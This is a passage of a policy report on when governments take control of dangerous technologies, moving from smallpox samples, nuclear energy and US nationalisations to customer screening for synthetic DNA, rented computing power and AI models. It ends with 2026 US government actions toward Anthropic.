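The inspections have not always been on time either. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none at the Russian laboratory between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years that included the COVID-19 pandemic. The most recent visits were to Russia in November 2025 and to Atlanta in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) reported that the inspectors in Atlanta again found nothing that needed immediate correction.

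WHO has much less power over these laboratories than the CDC has over a private company with a vial of anthrax. WHO can publish a critical report and ask for a plan of action, but it cannot fine a government or send in police. In 1994 Russia moved its samples from Moscow to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, without WHO's prior approval.

The choice of Vector was alarming. Two years earlier Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, had defected to the United States. He told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced several tons of smallpox virus for use as a weapon, and that Vector had been directly involved. If he was right, one of the two governments the world had trusted with the virus had also been mass-producing it. Moving the virus into two state laboratories left fewer places where an accident like Birmingham's could happen, but did nothing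 to stop a state from misusing it.

### How DNA synthesis weakened the monopoly

The two-laboratory arrangement was supposed to be temporary. A WHO committee recommended destroying the last samples by the end of 1993, and WHO's members later set a deadline of June 1999, then postponed destruction to allow research on vaccines and drugs. In 2024 they endorsed keeping the virus and plan to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

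Meanwhile, scientists had become much better at synthesizing viruses. In 2015 a group of WHO advisers concluded that the risk of smallpox returning had increased. In 2016 WHO's advisory committee learned that researchers had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. In 2024 a National Academies committee found that advances in gene editing and synthesis had "drastically altered" the potential for an outbreak or attack (Lowry, 2024, *Action Needed to Improve U.S. Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics, Vaccines, and Therapeutics*).

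This weakens the case for relying on state ownership, because guarding the known samples is enough only if nobody can get the virus any other way. For the same reason, destroying the samples might not get rid of the virus for good.

Those who want to keep the virus say that synthesis makes the argument over destruction largely pointless, and that scientists need the samples to develop treatments. Supporters of destruction say synthesis makes a complete ban more important, because if no government had a legitimate stock, the world could treat anyone who kept or made the virus as a criminal. Both sides have a point, but a ban would still need a way to catch violators.

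WHO has tried to extend its rules from samples of the smallpox virus to its DNA. It recommends that only the two laboratories hold more than 20% of the virus's genetic material and that nobody try to make live virus from it, but each country has to write these recommendations into its own rules. Much of the practical work of prevention now falls to the private companies that make DNA to order, which need to know what their customers are buying.

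The monopoly over smallpox samples was never complete. In 2014 someone found 16 old vials in an American facility, labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it. Six contained live virus. WHO staff watched as the vials were destroyed, more than 30 years after the rest of the world's laboratories had supposedly given up their stocks.

### The atomic monopoly and its retreat

The US government paid for the research and the plants in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and hired companies to run many of the plants. The bomb is the usual model for a state takeover of AI, but the government did not take it from a private company.

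The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* kept this arrangement after the war. It set up a programme for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", mainly uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the wartime plants and laboratories. Companies could work for the commission under contract but could not own the material.

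When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, there was almost no private nuclear industry to nationalise. Most BSL-4 laboratories also did not have to be taken from private owners, but the 1946 act went further by preventing a private nuclear industry from developing alongside the public one.

The monopoly soon hindered nuclear power. All parties wanted a civilian industry, but much of the information companies needed was secret, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In 1954 Congress replaced the law. The new law let companies own reactors under licence and gave them better access to technical information and patents. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* notes that the commission still owned the nuclear material, so power companies had to lease their fuel from the government.

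In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel as well, ending a ban that dated from 1946. After a transition that ended in mid-1973, the law required the owners of power reactors to own their fuel.

Nuclear technology had not become safer in the meantime. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1950s both it and the United States had hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful. Congress loosened its control because reactors could generate electricity that people would pay for, and because it thought licensing could manage the risks. Nuclear weapons had no lawful private customers, and the US government still owns all of the country's weapons. Danger alone does not explain why the government loosened its control over reactors but kept ownership of weapons.

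Critics of nationalisation think that Congress waited too long. In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform argues that the commission put weapons ahead of electricity, which is a reasonable criticism of the years before 1954. He also suggests that better priorities could have made electricity almost free, but this is speculation, since reactors are expensive to build whoever owns them.

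### Takeovers in wartime

Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* has the most useful list of other American cases. Hanna supports public ownership and wants the government to take over fossil-fuel companies, so we should expect a broad definition of nationalisation. Hanna counts a change of control as nationalisation even if the owners keep their property, so many of the wartime cases are what this report calls state control.

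When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its competing railway companies were in financial trouble and failing to coordinate the movement of troops and supplies, and their workers were threatening to strike. President Woodrow Wilson took control of nearly all the railways that December. The companies kept legal ownership, and the government paid them their average income from the previous three years, which most of them considered fair or even generous. The unions wanted the government to buy the railways permanently, but Congress returned them to private control in 1920.

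The government went further with radio, then a new technology of great military value. The Navy took over about 50 commercial stations and closed the rest, along with every amateur station. It also bought patents and equipment from two large companies. The Navy wanted to make its ownership permanent, but Congress refused to pass the necessary law after the war, and the industry went to a new private company, the Radio Corporation of America.

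In the Second World War the US government seized thousands of workplaces, including about 3,300 coal mines in 1943. It usually did so because of a strike, or because an employer refused to obey its rulings on pay and unions, rather than because a technology was dangerous. It took over railways in December 1943 to prevent a strike and gave them back about three weeks later. It also seized property belonging to Montgomery Ward, a department store chain, and soldiers removed the chairman, Sewell Avery, from the company's office in Chicago.

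Some of the wartime cases involved dangerous products. The government took shares in 17 American companies with German or Japanese owners, including the drug company Schering and the chemical company General Aniline & Film. It kept Schering until 1952 and General Aniline until 1965. But it also took a brewery and a champagne maker. The companies were all enemy-owned, so Schering is not evidence that governments nationalise drug companies because drugs are dangerous.

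President Harry Truman tried the same approach in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike threatened to close the steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unconstitutional eight weeks later, and Truman returned the mills.

### Airport screening after September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers got through airport checkpoints run by private security companies and took control of four airliners. The companies paid their staff badly, lost them quickly and had often broken federal rules.

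Both parties in Congress wanted the government to do more. Some Republicans wanted to keep the companies and have the government supervise them much more strictly, but Congress chose to have federal employees do the screening. President George W. Bush signed the law that November, and the new Transportation Security Administration recruited and trained about 60,000 people within its first year. The government took over the work without buying the companies, which lost their contracts. Federal employees still do the screening at nearly all large American airports, although a few airports use private screeners under federal supervision.

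This is the American case that best fits the idea that a catastrophe leads to a government takeover. But the government treated the airlines differently, even though the hijackers had used their aircraft as weapons. It gave them $5 billion in aid and offered up to $10 billion in loans and guarantees. Some airlines gave it the right to buy shares in return for guarantees, but it mostly didn't interfere with their management. The airlines needed money and stricter security, and the government could provide both without owning the airlines.

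### The rescues of 2008

During the financial crisis of 2008, the US government acquired large shares of several companies because they were about to fail. It took 77.9% of the insurer AIG and 36% of Citigroup, one of the largest American banks. In 2009 it took 60.8% of a new company that bought the best parts of General Motors out of bankruptcy.

These shares gave the government very different amounts of power. At Citigroup, it agreed to vote on most matters in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so its 36% stake gave it little say. At General Motors, it made the chairman's resignation a condition of more help even before it owned the company.

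For most practical purposes, the US government controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about 40% of American mortgages, without becoming their majority shareholder. It put both companies under the control of a federal regulator, took their profits and acquired the right to buy about 80% of their ordinary shares, but did not use that right. Formal ownership would have added trillions of dollars to the government's debts on paper.

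The US government sold its last AIG shares in 2012 and its last General Motors shares in 2013. It still controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac more than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

### What set off each takeover

| Case | Trigger | What the government took | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Eradication, then a fatal escape | The known samples, which laboratories gave up voluntarily | Since 1983 |
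| Atomic energy | A new weapon | Plants, nuclear material and weapons | Private reactors allowed from 1954 and private fuel from 1964; weapons still state-owned |
| Railways, 1917 | War and poor coordination | Control, with owners keeping their property | Just over two years; reversed |
| Plants and mines, 1941–45 | Mostly strikes in wartime | Control | Often weeks or months; reversed |
| Companies with enemy owners, 1940s | War | Shares, usually a majority | Typically seven years; reversed |
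| Airport screening | The attacks of September 2001 | The work, but not the companies | Since 2002; mostly not reversed |
| AIG and General Motors | Insolvency | Most of the shares | About four years; reversed |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Insolvency | Control, and an option to buy shares | More than a decade |

In wartime, the government usually took control of companies without taking ownership. Officials wanted to keep trains running and factories producing, and they could do that by giving orders to the existing managers. Once the war was over, they had little reason to keep control, and Congress was reluctant to let them.

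Insolvency more often led to ownership, because the government put in money and wanted something in return. It usually sold its shares when private investors were willing to buy them. The passenger railway company Amtrak is an exception. The government set it up in 1971 to take over loss-making services that private railways wanted to abandon, and still runs them because no private company has found a way to run the whole network at a profit. Schneier on Security's proposal for OpenAI and Anthropic also uses insolvency as the trigger for government ownership.

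Catastrophes are a less reliable guide to whether a government will take ownership. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government took over airport screening but not the airlines. The smallpox escape in Birmingham hastened the end of most collections of the virus, while the anthrax letters led to stricter rules for private laboratories. A catastrophe may persuade politicians that they have to act, but the easiest response that looks adequate is often a new rule.

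The smallpox virus and nuclear weapons are the only clear cases of governments keeping something for themselves because it could kill a great many people. Neither had a lawful private market, so government ownership deprived almost no one of profit. Nuclear reactors did have customers, and Congress let private companies own them. This suggests that a civilian market makes permanent state ownership much less likely, although three cases are too few to establish a rule.

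### What lists of nationalised industries leave out

Hanna's list shows that American governments take over private companies much more readily than their reputation suggests. In Bunk's *Nationalization Is as American as Apple Pie*, Hanna uses the same history to argue that people should stop treating nationalisation as an alien idea. The list supports that argument well, but we can't use it to estimate how often danger leads to state ownership, because it leaves out the dangerous industries that stayed private.

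Suppose there have been 20 very dangerous technologies and governments have nationalised two of them, or one in ten. A history of nationalisation would describe only those two, so a reader might easily conclude that governments usually take over dangerous technologies.

Cases where a government did not take ownership of a dangerous technology are easy to find. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. Two years later Congress required American plants to report the hazardous chemicals they kept, but it did not nationalise the chemical industry.

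Medicines have a similar history. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, which killed about 100 people, many of them children. Congress responded by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Most drug companies are still private, and the government can keep their products off the market.

American airlines have nearly always been private, though the government certifies their aircraft and pilots. Many European governments owned their national airlines for much of the twentieth century, but more because of national prestige and the cost of running routes than because flying was dangerous. Most of those governments later sold some or all of their shares but kept the safety rules.

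These examples are hand-picked too, so the true rate can't be estimated from them either. To do that, a researcher would have to list dangerous technologies without looking at who owned them, and then check what governments did. The researcher would still face awkward choices, such as whether to count nuclear weapons and nuclear power as one technology, which the state partly gave up, or as two, of which it kept the first and licensed the second.

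## How does customer screening work for DNA, computing power and AI models?

Guarding the known samples of smallpox does little good if someone can buy the virus's genes from a company and assemble them. The company could notice only if it checks what the customer is ordering and who the customer is. Banks have done similar checks for decades, and reformers have borrowed their know-your-customer (KYC) rules for companies that make DNA, rent out computing power or sell access to AI models.

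The table describes customer screening in the United States in December 2026. Sanctions law, which bars any American business from dealing with listed people, applies to DNA, computing power and AI models.

| | DNA | Computing power | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who screens | DNA makers and specialist screening services | Cloud companies, if the proposals pass | The AI company |
| What they check | The sequence and the customer | The customer's identity, its owners and how much computing it uses | Identity, and sometimes the customer's purpose |
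| Whom they report to | Federal authorities such as the FBI | The Commerce Department, if the proposals pass | Mostly up to the company |
| Does the law require it? | Only as a condition of federal research funding, in full from October 2027 | No general duty | No general duty |

### Screening DNA orders

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, so a customer can type out a sequence, send it to a company and receive the molecule by post. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus chemically, and private groups began looking for ways to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). By the mid-2000s companies could choose to use screening software.

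Software can compare a DNA order with the genes of known pathogens, but a match does not prove that the customer is dangerous, because vaccine researchers often order pieces of dangerous viruses. A company that checked only sequences would have to either turn those researchers away or supply anyone who ordered the same DNA, so companies have to check the customer as well.

The federal government first used its grants to encourage this. A framework from April 2024 told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research also told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's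 *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, once the new policy is fully in force, a university laboratory with a federal grant that wants a gene 1,500 nucleotides long will have to choose a supplier from a public list maintained by the Department of Health and Human Services. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and sends the sequence to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The service compares the sequence with NIST's list of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the service flags the order, it tells federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must report any concern it cannot resolve and keep its records for at least eight years.

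Under the policy, the government seems to receive more raw information than it does from banks. A bank reviews its alerts before deciding which to report, whereas the screening service apparently reports a flagged order even if the customer turns out to have a good explanation.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

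王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported several American experts' views of the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that suppliers only have to screen sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, so an attacker could order many short pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, worried about the benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require them to.

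The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The same gap weakens the gain-of-function rules. A supplier with some customers covered by the policy may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, could close this gap. It would make the Commerce Department write screening rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to people in the United States. Companies would have to verify each customer's "identity and legitimacy". To catch split orders, they would submit information about suspicious sequences to a shared system designed to protect customers' privacy. Auditors would place fake orders at random intervals to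 test the companies. An individual who broke the rules could owe up to $500,000 in damages, and a company up to $750,000. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks.

Klobuchar said the bill would ensure that sellers "know who their customers are and how they will use genetic material", according to Senator Cotton's office. Regulators require something similar of banks. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* shows that a House bill on the same subject went to committee in August 2026. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants sponsors to merge them and try again early in the next Congress.

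### Why AI companies asked for DNA screening

The bills have unusual supporters in the AI industry. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Meta's chief AI officer, and dozens of scientists and former officials signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has the full text. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names that foundation and the Institute for Progress, another think tank, as the main organisers.

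The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. They conceded that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed", but thought AI might gradually remove the need for expertise, which has kept most people from making biological weapons. They also wanted companies to keep records of every order, so that investigators could trace an attack even if no single piece of DNA had looked suspicious.

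AI companies would benefit from rules on DNA companies and would pay little for them. If a model gave someone a dangerous design despite its safeguards, a DNA company might still refuse to make it. Executives from several DNA companies signed too, including Emily Leproust, who runs Twist Bioscience, even though their companies would bear the cost. The DNA companies that screen also have a commercial motive, since they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

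An American law would not bind a supplier that sells only abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could still spread screening by making it a condition of selling to American customers. Banking standards spread through similar economic pressure. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening rules.

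### Checking who rents computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed bank-style customer checks to deal with this. Microsoft had already suggested the idea, but they worked it out in much more detail.

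They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because it would push those customers towards other suppliers. They also thought that renting out computing power gave the United States more control than selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment but nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country.

The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim measured in total computing operations. A cloud company can estimate this total from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time the customer uses them. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and a customer rents 25,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 10^19 operations a second, so they would reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The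 cloud company would have to finish its checks before then, and it could work out this deadline without seeing the customer's code or data.

Most of the checks are borrowed from banking. The cloud company would identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, verify those details against government registries, and ask what the computing was for. It would keep records and watch for changes, such as a customer that had promised only to run existing models but seemed to be training a new one. It would report "high-risk" customers to the government. These might include companies that were on sanctions or export-control lists, had strong links to a country of concern, or had no clear source of funds. A customer could also count as high-risk if it requested far more computing than existing frontier models had needed, and reporting such requests would give officials early warning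 of a leap in AI capabilities.

Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached in 2023. They expected the computing used in training to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest training runs would be eight to 64 times bigger after three years, and an unchanged threshold would cover many ordinary models, so they wanted the government to review it regularly.

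A customer could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting its order. If it rented 5,000 chips from each of five companies, no company would see more than 2 × 10^25 operations. Egan and Heim compare this to splitting cash deposits. They want cloud companies to share information about their customers, though competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a deposit, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links between data centres are slower than links within one.

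A more basic problem is that some of the largest developers own their computers. Google, for example, trains models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it has no outside supplier to check it. Egan and Heim thought such companies might have to keep similar records on themselves, but left the details to later research.

### The cloud rule that never took effect

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took up part of the idea, proposing a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, cloud companies would also have had to report any deal they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model useful for malicious hacking.

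The rule was in some ways much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme, which would have checked only the very largest customers. The rule covered foreign customers of all sizes, and it applied to companies that direct internet traffic or speed up websites, as Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains. The government would also have had to approve each company's identification programme in advance. But the rule did not require the same checks on American customers, so the government would have learned little from it about frontier models that American companies were training.

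The rule rested on an executive order on hacking that Trump signed in January 2021 and Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office, but a later presidential notice from GovInfo still cites the 2021 order. The Commerce Department could therefore probably revive the identification duties more easily than the AI reports. It has revived neither, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the rule as a proposal.

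Congress has approached the problem through export controls, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that these do not clearly cover chips that a customer rents remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict such access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, eeNews Europe reported, but it was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. Industry groups and some foreign governments are wary of giving the department so much power over an international business, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

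FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that closing the gap requires both a ban and KYC checks by cloud companies. This seems right, because a cloud company cannot refuse a banned customer it has not identified.

### Checking who uses an AI model

AI companies have mostly set their own rules about which customers to check. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they build products on some of its most advanced models. In 2026 it began a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, in which people who do defensive work face fewer restrictions if they verify their identity. Anthropic goes further by making organisations apply for access to Claude Mythos.

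These programmes let a company offer a hospital's security team a capability that it refuses to strangers. A filter that treated both alike would either block useful work or let some attacks through.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, make a similar argument about specialised AI tools that design proteins and genomes. Filters on these tools usually look for designs that resemble known pathogens, so they miss dangerous designs that don't. Scientists cannot yet reliably predict from sequence alone whether a new protein will be harmful. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the person is easier to judge than the design, and propose a three-tier scheme.

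In the first tier, researchers apply through their university, company or hospital. The institution confirms who they are and what they want the tool for, and the tool's provider decides which institutions to trust. A small protein model might be open to many institutions, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open to only a few with strong biosafety oversight. An independent researcher would need an institution to sponsor them. The provider would also refuse anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons law.

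The second tier screens the designs, but only to decide when a person should take a closer look. If someone working on a flu vaccine generates something that looks like a flu protein, a reviewer can see that it fits the project and let the work continue. If the same user had claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes, the reviewer would have a reason to ask questions.

The third tier looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged designs or work that drifts from the stated purpose. Only a person could suspend an account. Companies would share the names of users and institutions they had cut off, so that a banned user could not move to a competitor.

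The scheme would have stopped someone like Larry Wayne Harris, who invented a laboratory to buy plague bacteria, if the company had contacted the institution itself. It would probably have approved Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, because he worked at a respected laboratory and had a good reason to study anthrax. Feldman and colleagues accept that a careful insider is hard to catch and that a government could set up a fake research institute. They see the scheme mainly as a defence against people acting alone.

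### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank can spot some suspicious transactions even if it knows little about the customer. Six cash deposits of $9,500, for example, look odd whoever makes them. An AI company has a harder time judging text, because a student, a vaccine developer and someone planning an attack could all ask the same question about how a virus evades the immune system. Feldman and colleagues try to solve this by comparing what users do with what they said they would do. That works for a narrow project, but a user who declares an interest in "infectious disease" gives the reviewer almost nothing to compare.

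Specialised biology tools therefore suit KYC better than chatbots do. They have fewer users, most of whom already work for an institution that can vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that much of the public has legitimate uses for a general-purpose chatbot.

A bank can often freeze suspicious money, a DNA company can hold back a parcel, and a cloud company can interrupt a training run before the model is finished. An AI company that becomes suspicious after its model has answered can close the account, but the user still has the answer.

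KYC doesn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because there is no provider to check who they are. Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud companies would not help much, since it is designed for training and explicitly leaves out the computing needed to run a finished model. Feldman and colleagues want the most capable biology models kept off the open market, and suggest that the government could use research funding or export controls to achieve this. These measures might slow the spread of new models, but could not recall those that people have already downloaded.

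DNA screening has the advantage that a company can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer designed it with a closed AI model, an open one or no AI at all. But it is an incomplete defence because, as Gronvall points out, scientists can also modify DNA without ordering it from scratch.

Voluntary checks may also disappear when they become expensive. Egan and Heim describe how banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. An AI company that loses sales by checking its customers carefully will be similarly tempted to neglect those checks, and no regulator can fine it for doing them badly.

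### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in confidential plans. A system that links these conversations to users' passports and searches them for suspicious patterns could expose much more than a bank statement does. It could also discourage innocent people from asking sensitive questions.

Defenders reply that a supplier can do useful checks without reading everything. The cloud scheme is the best example, since it relies on identity documents and chip-hours that the company needs for billing anyway. Egan and Heim did not propose inspecting customers' data, partly because they expected a backlash and because some cloud services make inspection technically impossible. As a result, the cloud company may not know whether a customer is training a model or running one, since both can use a great deal of computing.

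The reply is weaker for AI models. Checking identity at the start reveals little about a user, but Feldman and colleagues' second and third tiers require the company to examine what users produce. Feldman and colleagues argue that researchers already accept institutional approval and oversight for laboratory work, so one more form is a small burden. That argument is reasonable for scientists who use a genome-design tool at work, but it does not justify monitoring everyone who uses a chatbot at home.

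American law may offer little protection. The *Miller* ruling on bank records might also apply to chat logs, although the Supreme Court could decide to protect conversations with AI as it has protected mobile-phone location records. Until it does, a company that keeps detailed logs cannot promise its customers that the government will never see them.

### Who should keep the list of approved users?

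A government can list the people companies must refuse, as with sanctions, or the people they may accept, as with select agents. The second method gives the government far more control, because new users need its permission.

Companies have some advantages in keeping a list of approved customers. They can see how customers use a model and cut one off within minutes. Letting several companies decide who gets access also makes it harder for a government to deny its critics a general-purpose technology.

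But a company earns money from each customer it approves, and TD Bank showed how badly a business can police its paying customers. A company may also refuse people unfairly. If companies shared a list of banned users, one mistake could shut a biologist out of every important tool, much as one bank's mistake shut Alida out of every bank in Maryland. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each company, a serious weakness in a scheme that depends on shared bans.

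The government has criminal and intelligence records that companies lack, and courts can review its decisions. Feldman and colleagues would have companies and institutions vet users at first, but think federal officials might eventually need to vet users of the most dangerous biology models, perhaps through the Department of Energy or the CDC. The government would then keep a register of those models, and research institutions would still do much of the checking. Feldman and colleagues admit this would be the hardest version to set up.

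Federal approval seems workable for a few tools with several thousand expert users, if applicants get prompt decisions and can appeal them. For a general chatbot, officials would have to decide which members of the public could use an ordinary tool for work and study.

The November 2026 DNA policy stops well short of this. The government lists approved suppliers and sets screening standards, but the supplier still decides whether to accept each customer. A supplier removed from the list would lose its federally funded customers but could still sell to everyone else. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would let a court order a supplier to stop breaking the rules, but the supplier would still choose its customers. So neither measure alone would meet the test for the weak version of the claim.

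## How much control do governments now have over frontier AI?

A company does not need the federal government's permission to release a frontier model in the United States, but the government can put pressure on AI companies in other ways. In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from defence contracting, and in June the Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to switch off its two best models.

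### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute was about what the armed forces could use Claude for. In 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from setting their own exceptions.

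When Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, Hegseth gave it until 27 February to comply, and threatened either to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply-chain risk. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the military needed Claude and the second that using it was unsafe. When the deadline passed, Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

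The label lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its contracts, even as a subcontractor. Congress created it mainly to prevent sabotage, such as a foreign adversary hiding a back door in military equipment. Anthropic was the first American company known to receive it. The Pentagon relied on two laws, one about military systems and one about federal purchasing in general, and Anthropic challenged the use of each in a separate court. In March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the use of the first law because the label looked like punishment for Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the use of the second while it considered the case.

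Like any customer, the Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms and bought its AI elsewhere. The label went further because it also restricted what other contractors could use in their work for the Pentagon. That could cost Anthropic far more than one contract, since many of its business customers also sell to the military. Anthropic still did not change its terms, so being able to punish the company did not give the government control over what Claude was used for.

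### The June executive order

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the voluntary review of new models and told officials to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building will qualify.

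Besides giving the government up to 30 days' early access to a covered model, a developer can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. A model that finds security holes is most useful to these organizations if they get it before attackers do.

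The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software vulnerabilities would not qualify.

The order rests on the president's general authority over federal agencies, so it directs officials and, unlike Biden's 2023 order, places no duty on any company. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can bring these cases because hacking is already a federal crime, but the cases target people who misuse models rather than the companies that make them.

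*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the executive order is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May, so lobbying in the final days apparently changed little. Officials then had 60 days to design the review. They finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what developers have agreed to do or what happens if a model tests badly.

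### How a ban on foreign users switched off two models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut down both models. The department lifted the ban on 30 June.

The ban applied only to foreigners, but a company that does not know its users' nationalities can hardly obey it without cutting everyone off. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not be enough, because millions of foreign nationals live in the United States. Better identity checks would have made the ban easier to obey, but they would also make it easier for the government to exclude a particular group of users in future.

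The Commerce Department's power over foreign access comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is also the basis for its controls on advanced chips and on know-how about pathogens. Under its export rules, the department can write to a single company and immediately require a licence for particular exports, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. It did this in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of its best AI chips to China. The 2018 act also exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review.

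It is less certain that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's weights. The same doubt applies to remotely rented chips, which is why Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act. The ban lasted only 18 days, so a court had little time to settle the question.

For those 18 days, the Commerce Department decided who could use two of the world's most capable models, and nobody could. This is the clearest case so far of the US government controlling the release of a frontier model, and it did so without taking a stake in Anthropic.

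### Is federal approval a legal duty?

Accounts of the June review differ on how voluntary it is. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes developers as "voluntold", meaning the government has volunteered them.

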